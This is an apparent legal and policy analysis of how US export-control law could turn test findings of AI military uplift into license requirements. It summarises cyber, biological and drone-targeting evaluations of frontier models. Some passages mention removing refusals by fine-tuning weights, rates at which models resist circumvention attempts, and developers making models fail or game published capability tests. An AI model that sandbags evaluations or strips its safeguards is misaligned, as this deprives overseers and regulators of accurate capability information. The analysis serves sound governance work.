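# Export controls on AI model weights as a way to act on findings of military uplift

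## Model weights, military uplift and how export licensing works

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country or to a foreign person. States use them to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from rival armed forces. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of these civilian products. Since January 2025, the US government has twice tried to apply export controls to AI models. The first attempt was a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which BIS deleted in November 2026 after not enforcing it for more than a year. The second was an order in June 2026 that took two of Anthropic's models offline.

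Both attempts address the same practical problem, which is that nobody is required to act when a test shows that an AI model would make a foreign military more capable. Someone with legal power has to turn that result into a rule the developer must obey, and export law is one of the few bodies of US law that already exist for roughly that purpose.

### Model weights and access to a model

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by running vast quantities of data through the model on specialized chips and gradually adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, an early 2025 client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. Training takes enormous computing power, but copying the finished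 file takes almost none. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and this is the feature that matters most for export law.

Most users never have a copy of the weights. They send questions through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the developer's servers. The servers run the model and send back only the answer, so the developer can log what people ask, refuse some requests, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer monitoring them, and can keep using it after the developer withdraws it. They can also train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), which can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. This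 matters a great deal to an armed force that does not want an American company to see its questions. For many other purposes, users need only the answers, so keeping the weights in the country does not necessarily keep the model's capabilities from users abroad.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Currently, the split falls roughly along national lines. In July 2026 the National Law Review described the leading US models as closed and the leading Chinese ones as downloadable and able to run anywhere. The Chinese company Z.ai, for instance, released GLM-5.2 that June with open weights under a permissive license.

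### Military uplift

Military uplift is the gain in military capability that an actor gets from a model, compared with what it could do without that model. A hypothetical example from conventional arms shows why the comparison matters. Suppose an army needs sixty ordinary artillery shells to destroy a bridge, and a foreign supplier offers it guided shells that can do the job with four. The uplift is a saving of fifty-six shells per bridge, along with less firing time and less exposure for the gun crews. If the army already buys guided shells from someone else, and needs five of those per bridge, the uplift from the new shells is only one shell per bridge. If the crews cannot program the guidance, there is no uplift.

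A finding of uplift from an AI model must likewise specify the actor, the task, and the baseline, which is what the actor would otherwise use. That could be its own engineers, a search engine, an older model, or an open-weight model it has already downloaded. A high score on an exam about missile design does not establish any of these, though it may be a reason to look further. Much of the disagreement about results is about the baseline. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that the software flaws its model had found were minor and that other public models could find them too, according to Rozenshtein.

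The nearest thing to "uplift" in export law is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives BIS its authority. Under its statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811), the government is to use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact and only as far as necessary. One stated purpose is to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, where that contribution would prove detrimental to US national security. The provision sets no baseline and no threshold for "significant", so an official could plausibly read it to cover a model that helps a foreign army a great deal in absolute terms, even if a rival's model would have helped just as much.

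### How the EAR and the ITAR divide the field

Two sets of rules cover most of what might interest a foreign military. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern the defense articles and services on the US Munitions List. Under ECRA, BIS issues and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with dual-use items. The Congressional Research Service (2018) defines these as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications.

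BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes from the EAR any item that is exclusively controlled by the State Department or certain other agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company unsure which agency has jurisdiction can ask the State Department for a formal determination. Military usefulness alone does not decide the question, since machine tools that can make missile parts are still dual-use goods. A general-purpose language model has obvious civilian uses, so the EAR is the natural place to start. A model built to guide a weapon might well fall under the State Department instead.

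### From an item to a license

According to BIS, an exporter's obligations depend on five things: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient is involved in. Exporters assess these themselves, usually before any official knows about the transaction.

The licensing process begins with whether the item is "subject to the EAR", or within BIS's jurisdiction. BIS claims jurisdiction over everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (25 percent by value for most destinations). The main exclusion for software and technology is for published material. Unclassified software or technology is generally not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further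 spread, for example by posting it on an open website, with exceptions for some encryption software and some files for making firearms.

Foreign direct product rules extend US jurisdiction further. Under these rules, an item made entirely abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The standard example is a chip from an Asian factory that runs on American-designed machinery. Each rule pairs a product test with a test of destination or end user, so the same chip may be subject to the EAR when shipped to one customer but not to another. Until November 2026, one of these rules applied to model weights from foreign data centers with certain controlled chips, and it covered every destination.

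To find out whether an item needs a license, the exporter turns to the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 5D002, the ECCN for encryption software, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. An E in place of the D would stand for technology, roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS leaves classification to exporters and holds them responsible for getting it right. The ECCN and the destination together show whether a license requirement applies. Items that are subject to the EAR but fit no entry are classified as EAR99, and most of those can go to most countries without a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the entry BIS wrote for model weights, ECCN 4E091, came off the list on November 19, 2026.

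An unlisted item may still need a license, because BIS applies its prohibitions on certain end uses, end users and embargoed destinations to everything subject to the EAR. These end-use controls generally depend on what the exporter knows. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a recent example involving listed chips. A supplier of advanced chips now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a stated amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. Holland & Knight note that BIS presumes the supplier knew if the data center will not give enough information about its customers. BIS can also create a license requirement directly by telling a company that a given transaction carries an unacceptable risk. When it does this privately,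 in what practitioners call an "is informed" letter, the requirement binds only that company, takes effect at once and is not published as a rule.

Export rules require a license for certain acts, and owning a dangerous item is not one of them. BIS defines four acts that matter here, and the table applies each to an imaginary developer in California.

| Act | Definition | Example with a weights file |
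|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | The developer uploads the file to a server in Germany |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The German data center sends the file to Singapore |
| In-country transfer | Changing the end user or end use within one foreign country | The German data center hands the file to another German firm |
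| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An engineer in California, a citizen of India, studies the file |

A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. It counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. The category matters a great deal to AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers. It excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. When BIS gave weights an E code in 2025, it treated them as technology, so the control could apply to sharing weights with foreign staff.

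A company that stores an unclassified file abroad has not exported it if the file is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and the company does not deliberately keep it in a country under a US arms embargo. Passing on the key requires the same authorization as passing on the file if the person who does it knows that an unauthorized release will follow. A user abroad who only sends questions to a hosted model receives neither the file nor the key, and lawyers dispute whether any of the four acts covers this use.

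If the answers so far indicate that a license is required, the exporter checks for a license exception, which lifts the requirement without an application if stated conditions are met. WilmerHale explains that the 2025 control on weights included an exception that let developers send controlled weights without a license to companies based in certain allied countries, if they met certification and reporting duties. Exceptions mostly help with requirements that come from the control list, so companies can more easily be exempted from these than from requirements BIS imposes in other ways. BIS's *Steps regarding License Exceptions* rules out exceptions for some other prohibitions, including those on supporting weapons proliferation and on breaching a BIS order. Exceptions are also seldom available for end-use controls.

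If no exception fits, the company applies for a license. BIS judges the application under a review policy that it has set in advance for that kind of item and destination. The policy may be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review, which favors neither outcome. This policy can matter more than the license requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which changed the odds of getting a license but not the need for one. The new policy also requires certifications, nine by the National Law Review's count, including commitments by cloud companies not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. A license to export one item can thus restrict weights that are on no control list, by making the restriction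 a condition of the export.

### Penalties

Under the penalty section of the U.S. Code, a person who willfully violates ECRA or the rules under it faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties require no proof of willfulness. Congress set the civil maximum for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and agencies adjust the $300,000 for inflation. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* listed the adjusted amount as $374,474 in August 2026, the same as in 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that agencies could not raise their penalties in 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the consumer price data for October 2025.

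The fixed sum is small for a large AI developer. Twice the value of the transaction could be much more, though that value is hard to determine if the company gave its weights away. Companies probably worry more about losing their export privileges. BIS's *Penalties* describes denial orders that bar a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and make it unlawful for others to join it in one. Denials that follow certain criminal convictions can last ten years. BIS can also issue a temporary order of up to 180 days, without hearing the company first, to stop a violation it considers imminent or ongoing.

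### The chain from a finding to a restriction

The five facts in BIS's guidance do not include the result of any test. An exporter can answer every one of them correctly without knowing or caring whether its product would help a foreign army, because somebody in government is supposed to have thought about that earlier, when writing the list or the end-use control. For a finding of military uplift to change what an AI developer does, it has to get into this machinery from outside and then make it through to the end:

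1. Finding. Someone tests the model, concludes that it gives a particular kind of actor a military advantage, and gets that conclusion to officials who can act on it.
2. Controlled item. Officials connect the conclusion to something within BIS's jurisdiction, such as the weights, by way of a list entry, an end-use control or a letter to the developer.
3. Controlled act. The developer, or someone else who holds the item, is about to do something with it that counts as an export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export.
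4. License decision. No exception applies, and BIS refuses the license or grants it on conditions that deal with the danger in the finding.
5. Actual restriction. The decision keeps the capability from the military in question, which it will not do if that military has already downloaded the file or can get an equally good model elsewhere.

If any step in this chain fails, a finding of military uplift won't have its intended effect, however sound the test behind it. The question is whether US export law can take such a finding through every step.

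## What tests show about military use, and who receives the results

Most published findings about the military use of AI models concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the number of studies that benchmark language models grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. Only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

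### Cyberattacks

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

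The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. Weeks later, in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from later in its development. This version finished the 32 steps in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32 steps in three of ten.

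AISI ran the models alone and compared them with each other, so this tested capability, not uplift. An armed force that already employs good hackers might save some of those 20 hours of work. A force without them might gain a new ability, if it can first get into the network.

OpenAI has made the strongest public claim about cyber capability. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, designates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that the company was not ruling this out. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human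 help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included this material, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system.

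This is better evidence of a serious threat than the AISI result because the targets were hardened, though OpenAI was assessing its own product. It is still not quite a finding of uplift, because the Critical threshold doesn't specify an actor or a baseline. A model could meet it without giving much help to an intelligence service that already knows of many undisclosed software flaws.

### Chemical and biological weapons

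Developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are closer to a definition of uplift. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets the threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. This specifies both an actor (a non-expert) and a baseline (publicly available research or tools), but it is hard to test because asking volunteers to build the weapon would be unethical.

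Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came about as close as a public study can to testing for military uplift. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

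Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with models completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, so the trial could not have detected a modest difference in completion. The group with models generally got further through the procedures, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The researchers pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have improved since mid-2025, so the result may be out of date. The trial also tested novices, while a military laboratory employs trained biologists, so it offers little basis for guessing what a model would add to their work.

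*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, distinguishes between helping a user create a new plan and helping improve an existing one. The second kind of help is probably more useful to a state program with its own experts. By one of the paper's measures, models produced expert-level instructions across the weapons fields tested, but gave material uplift only in the radiological field. A model can therefore produce expert-level instructions without adding much to what the user could have found elsewhere.

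Studies that measure effects on actual weapons development are rare because they are expensive and face legal and ethical limits, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Chemical weapons have received less attention than biological ones, and some testers withhold their results altogether. Officials with access to classified work may therefore know much more than the public record shows.

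### Conventional arms

Models are tested much less for their ability to help with conventional arms, partly because developers have not committed to such testing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that OpenAI's framework does not call for evaluating a model's ability to help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. Some general surveys of AI risk also omit the subject. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, says that military applications matter but covers only non-military settings.

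The main exception is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on September 10, 2026. Anthropic tested whether models could locate people from their photos and posts, and whether they could write flight software for small armed drones. In the drone tests, a model wrote code, flew a simulated drone, received the kind of data a human engineer would get from a test flight, and tried again. One task was to steer the drone into a vehicle that someone had marked in the first camera image. Another was to drop a payload within five meters of a target, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

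| Model | Hits on a parked, brightly colored car | Hits on a car at road speed | Flights dropping within 5 m of a moving target | Median error in locating a photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 76% | 181 km |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 77% | 37 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 69% | 47 km |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 53% | 385 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | under 50% | 384 km |

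No model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. When Anthropic cut off the satellite navigation signal, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights within five meters of the destination, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 meters away. In guessing where photographs were taken, the two Mythos models had smaller errors than elite players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images, though the players' error of 151 km was measured on different pictures.

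Anthropic states that it did not measure uplift directly. The strike rates may be too high because the simulation was simpler than a battlefield. But the models worked without the internet or a human partner, and a weapons engineer would have both, so Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound. The results do show that models differ a great deal at this work, and that the best model at guiding drones is not the best at finding people.

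A few other tests cover nearby skills. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models the documents that a military staff would receive at the start of a crisis and asked for an analysis of the mission. The best model satisfied 62 percent of the experts' requirements. Models were weakest on judgments they had to infer, and each brief they wrote contained three to five errors that the experts had flagged in advance. The study had no briefs by human officers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a staff would plan better with a model than without one.

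Anthropic has also published results from Drone-Bench, in which Andon Labs tested whether models could make a drone find and follow a person through an office. On four of five sub-tasks, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a baseline set by humans working with coding agents, but in the full demonstration it flew the drone into a wall. In a separate benchmark, also called DroneBench, Holder found that recent models succeeded more than half the time on four drone-control tasks. None of these tests involves designing a warhead or an explosive.

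Anthropic (2026) included conventional weapons development among the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, in a category that covers software for firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs. With one exception, the misuse in Anthropic's report involved models below its Fable and Mythos class. These cases are evidence that people want AI help with weapons, but they don't show how much better the resulting weapons were.

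### Who receives the results

The developer usually learns a result first. Neither the export rules described earlier nor the June 2026 executive order on AI testing requires it to look for military uplift or to report any it finds. After its Astra assessment, OpenAI followed a policy it wrote itself in delaying parts of the model's development and release, adding safeguards, and planning to give only a small group of testers its most advanced cyber functions at first. Anthropic likewise shares intelligence about misuse with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to Anthropic.

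Some results reach the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, through voluntary agreements with the major developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and does not mention conventional arms. Lawfare suggests that developers have a reason to take part, because no company would want to be caught bypassing federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks. But officials were not using these reviews to block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

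CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, which should make it easy to share test results, but nothing in the June order requires CAISI to send them to BIS. The public may also hear less about CAISI's work in future. In *CAISI Letter*, US Senator Budd (2026) responds to reports that CAISI was directed to stop publishing its findings, and asks two White House officials to let publication continue where possible.

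The third recipient is the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cyber agency. Its role comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several departments 60 days to create a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they can help choose.

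The order attaches few consequences to the label, and most concern defense against hackers, such as getting covered models to operators of critical infrastructure. It contains no instruction to refer a covered model to BIS. It also deals only with cyber capability, so a finding about drones or pathogens falls outside this review. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that a developer can decline to take part but cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label. The developer may not learn the result, since officials share assessments only "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no right enforceable in court.

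Under the order, nothing in the section on model testing is to be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing process for new models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) overstates this as an explicit prohibition. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which would include BIS's power to require export licenses. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models that the government had already previewed. The law firm HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the review is. A developer that declines review risks a sudden export restriction, although Anthropic cooperated and still faced one.

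In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director said that his agency wanted access to "all the models" and would take advantage of it. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the review was fully operational, and that the White House had told developers the review would exclude open-weight models. The NSA was already using a version of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It therefore receives findings both as a judge of danger and as a customer, and it may see a model that is very good at breaking into networks as an asset. The order does not require it to seek restrictions on such a model's export.

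### Why a finding does not fit a control list

If a finding reaches BIS and officials want to turn it into an entry on the Commerce Control List, the entry has to use a property that exporters can check, because exporters classify their own products. The maker of a machine tool, for example, can measure how accurately the tool cuts, but a model's uplift can change while its weights file stays the same.

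As with the artillery shells, uplift depends on who the actor is and what it already has. An armed force might already have Kimi K3 and be willing to fly whatever code a model writes. Based on Anthropic's simulation, switching to Opus 5 would raise its hit rate on a parked car from 15 to 80 percent, a gain of 65 percentage points. For dropping a payload on a stationary target, the gain would be at most 17 points, since K3 already succeeds in 83 percent of flights. Both gains will shrink when someone publishes a better open-weight model, even though Opus 5 will not have changed.

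Safeguards also affect test results. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that a content filter had cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's planning briefs partway through. Someone who has the weights can avoid both protections, so testing the hosted service would understate the capabilities that exporting the weights provides.

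### One result written three ways

In Anthropic's parked-car test, Opus 5 wrote code that hit the car in 80 percent of launches. Officials drafting an export control from this result would aim for a list entry that covers models able to do the same.

The simplest entry would cover the weights of any model trained with more than a set number of operations. BIS set a threshold of this kind, 10^26 operations, in January 2025. Developers can work out the number from their own records, but it doesn't measure how well a model programs drones. The entry would cover a model above the threshold that could not write flight code and miss a smaller model that wrote it well. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lead over the Mythos models partly to its methods. Opus 5 made smaller edits between flights and built its own physics model of the drone to test its code before launch. Nobody could infer these methods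 from a count of training operations. If the Mythos models took more computing power to train than Opus 5, a threshold set between them would cover both Mythos models and leave out Opus 5, the best of the three at programming drones.

A benchmark score is closer to the concern. The entry could cover any model that hits the parked car in at least half of its launches in a specified simulator. That would include Opus 5 and both Mythos models but exclude Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 put 53 percent of its drops close to a moving target. Mythos 5 would be a borderline case. It hit the car in 53 percent of 60 launches, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 41 to 66 percent even if each launch counts as independent. Another run of the same test could easily put it below the threshold.

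Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. AISI limits some of its cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens per task, and without the limit, success rates are so high that its usual measure stops working. A developer who wanted a low score could allow fewer tokens or fewer practice flights. BIS could specify these conditions in the entry, but then developers could train for the published test or make sure their models failed it. Keeping the test secret, as with the NSA's benchmark, would prevent this, but then exporters could not classify their own models.

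The third option is to describe a function. An entry for models "designed to write guidance software for armed drones" would cover a small model a defense contractor built for that purpose, but not Opus 5, which is a general-purpose model. Changing "designed to write" to "capable of writing" would cover Opus 5, but also Sonnet 5, which hit the car only 5 percent of the time, and probably most models that can program. The same skills are used to build drones for farming and for search and rescue. Officials could instead control the finished guidance code, since an engineer can inspect what it does, but the weights of the model that wrote it would remain uncontrolled.

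BIS could avoid drafting a general parameter by naming a particular model in a letter to its developer, but officials would then have to judge, for each model, how much uplift is too much.

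## The legal routes from a finding to a license requirement

US officials have five main ways to turn a finding of military uplift into a license requirement. BIS can add a lasting entry to the Commerce Control List or a temporary one in the 0Y521 series. The Commerce Department can control a technology that the government has identified as "emerging" or "foundational" under 50 U.S.C. § 4817, part of ECRA. BIS can also use its end-use controls, which include the power to tell a single company by letter that it needs a license. Finally, the State Department can designate a model as a defense article under the ITAR.

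Suppose CAISI tests an American closed-weight model and finds that four engineers can design a working seeker with it, while similar teams without it fail. A seeker is the sensor and electronics in the nose of a guided munition that find the target. The developer is about to copy the weights to a data center in Singapore, and officials fear that a Chinese missile laboratory will obtain them. BIS has deleted ECCN 4E091, so the weights fit no entry on the control list, and the developer can send them without a license unless officials find a way to require one.

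### A new entry on the Commerce Control List

BIS adds an entry to the Commerce Control List by amending the EAR, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The legal criterion is little more than ECRA's general policy on items that contribute significantly to another country's military potential. The statute sets no standard of proof, and a test result is neither necessary nor sufficient for adding an entry. The entry binds everyone within BIS's jurisdiction who holds the item, and it lasts until BIS removes it.

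BIS can move quickly when it acts alone, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. The President must still notify two congressional committees in advance and explain the reasons for an amendment to the controls. The process is much slower when the United States waits for other countries. Many entries on the control list come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states, including Russia, that agrees by consensus on what its members should control. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* came out in February 2023, fourteen months after the meeting where members made those decisions.

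In the seeker case, as with the drone results, officials would have trouble drafting the control because CAISI's finding is about what four people did with one model. BIS may also lack the staff to find a good parameter. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, 2021) found that the responsible agencies lacked the technical capacity to design effective controls on technologies such as AI.

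### The temporary 0Y521 series

BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012 for items that seem to need control but don't yet have their own entry. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that marks the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. Commerce can add an item after determining, with the agreement of Defense and State, that the item "may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States" or that foreign policy reasons justify control. Exporters then need a license for every destination except Canada. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the only license exception covers certain shipments for the US government.

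The first half of this test fits a finding of uplift poorly, because it concerns the advantage to the United States. American companies already design seekers, so the model might add little to US forces even if it would greatly strengthen a weaker army. Officials could argue that keeping the model out of foreign hands is itself the advantage. Otherwise they would have to rely on foreign policy reasons, for which the rules set no threshold.

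However, the series largely solves the drafting problem. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which lists the 0Y521 items, a description can identify an item by its model number. A 2015 entry covers a single product, the XBS Epoxy system, which hides components from x-ray imaging. BIS could presumably list the seeker model by name too, and the license requirement would bind everyone who holds a copy, not only the developer.

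BIS used the series for AI software in January 2020, when it listed a kind of program that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images and other geographic data. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) set out four functions, all of which a program had to have:

1. It gives the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples for the network to learn from.
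2. It adjusts the scale, color and rotation of those examples to make them more alike.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in new imagery.

The military use is easy to guess, since an analyst who can train a program to find one type of vehicle could presumably train it to find missile launchers. But the published rule does not describe this use or report any evidence of a military advantage, and states only that the departments made the required determination. An official signed it on December 17, 2019, and it took effect twenty days later, with comments to follow. The description was so narrow that a program with every listed feature except the graphical interface would have fallen outside it.

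In *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), the law firm Akin Gump distinguished this holding control from the emerging-technology controls on AI that BIS was then studying under ECRA.

A 0Y521 entry lasts one year. BIS can grant two one-year extensions if the United States has proposed the control to a multilateral group. Any further extension requires a determination by the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The government proposed the geospatial control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the group did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explained that limited talks in 2021 had also left too little time to discuss the proposal, and extended the control to January 6, 2023.

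Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that BIS was preparing to make the control permanent, but BIS does not seem to have done so. In June 2026 the supplement still said the software would become EAR99 on January 6, 2023, and its last amendment was in January 2022. The software's presence in the table is little evidence that the control is still in force, since the epoxy is also still listed and its date passed in 2016. Unless BIS moved the software to another entry, the control lapsed after three years.

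The short life of a 0Y521 control may not be a serious defect for an AI model, because open-weight models might well be able to design the same seeker three years after the test. Mayer Brown, a law firm, suggests in an analysis for Mondaq (2026) that BIS could publish a 0Y521 control once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. Such a control is probably the best of the five routes for the weights in the hypothetical. Defense and State would still both have to agree, and either might object if it wanted allies to have the model. The control would also do little about a laboratory that uses the model through an API without needing the weights.

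### Emerging and foundational technologies

Congress passed section 4817 in 2018 to deal with important technologies not yet on the control lists. Lawyers often call it section 1758, its number in the original act. Under this section, titled *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* in the U.S. Code, the President leads a continuing process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The process excludes technologies already under certain other controls, including those on the Munitions List.

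Of the five routes, only this one has a statutory list of what officials must consider. They must use public and classified information, including relevant intelligence from the Director of National Intelligence, so they could take CAISI's result into account. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. These questions are closer to the baseline in a finding of uplift than anything in the other routes' tests. If a Chinese open-weight model could already design the seeker, officials would have a strong reason not to identify the American one.

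Once the government has identified a technology, Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on it. At a minimum, Commerce must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. It can do this by publishing rules or through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". The June 2026 letter to Anthropic cited this power.

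Commerce can use the interim power only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the identification process must include a notice and comment period. The text does not specify whether the comment period has to come before an interim control. If it does, the seeker case could take months. Otherwise, Commerce could write to the developer at once, though the developer could argue that nobody had properly identified its model.

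It could also dispute whether the model is a "technology". Mayer Brown notes that ECRA defines technology as including information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and that the EAR use the word "required" instead. A seeker fits these definitions better than most examples, because the model supplies design information for a specific weapon part. But the finding shows only that four particular engineers needed the model. Other engineers designed seekers for decades without it, so it is hard to call it necessary in the ordinary sense.

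Another obstacle is an exception for certain information. US sanctions law protects "informational materials", such as publications and films, from some presidential controls. Commerce cannot use section 4817 to control technology described in the same sanctions provision, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the protection as a limit that the EAR lack. A developer could therefore argue that a model or its answers are informational materials, at least against a control that rests on section 4817. The argument seems stronger for answers than for weights, because people do not read weights.

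A section 4817 control has no fixed expiry date. The State Department must propose it to the relevant multilateral groups, and if they have not adopted it within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control.

### End-use controls

In the EAR, section 744.21 covers military end uses and end users in general, and section 744.22 covers military intelligence. Under both, an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use or user, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of one. The exporter does not need to know anything about uplift, and it cannot identify its customer from a finding that its model can design seekers.

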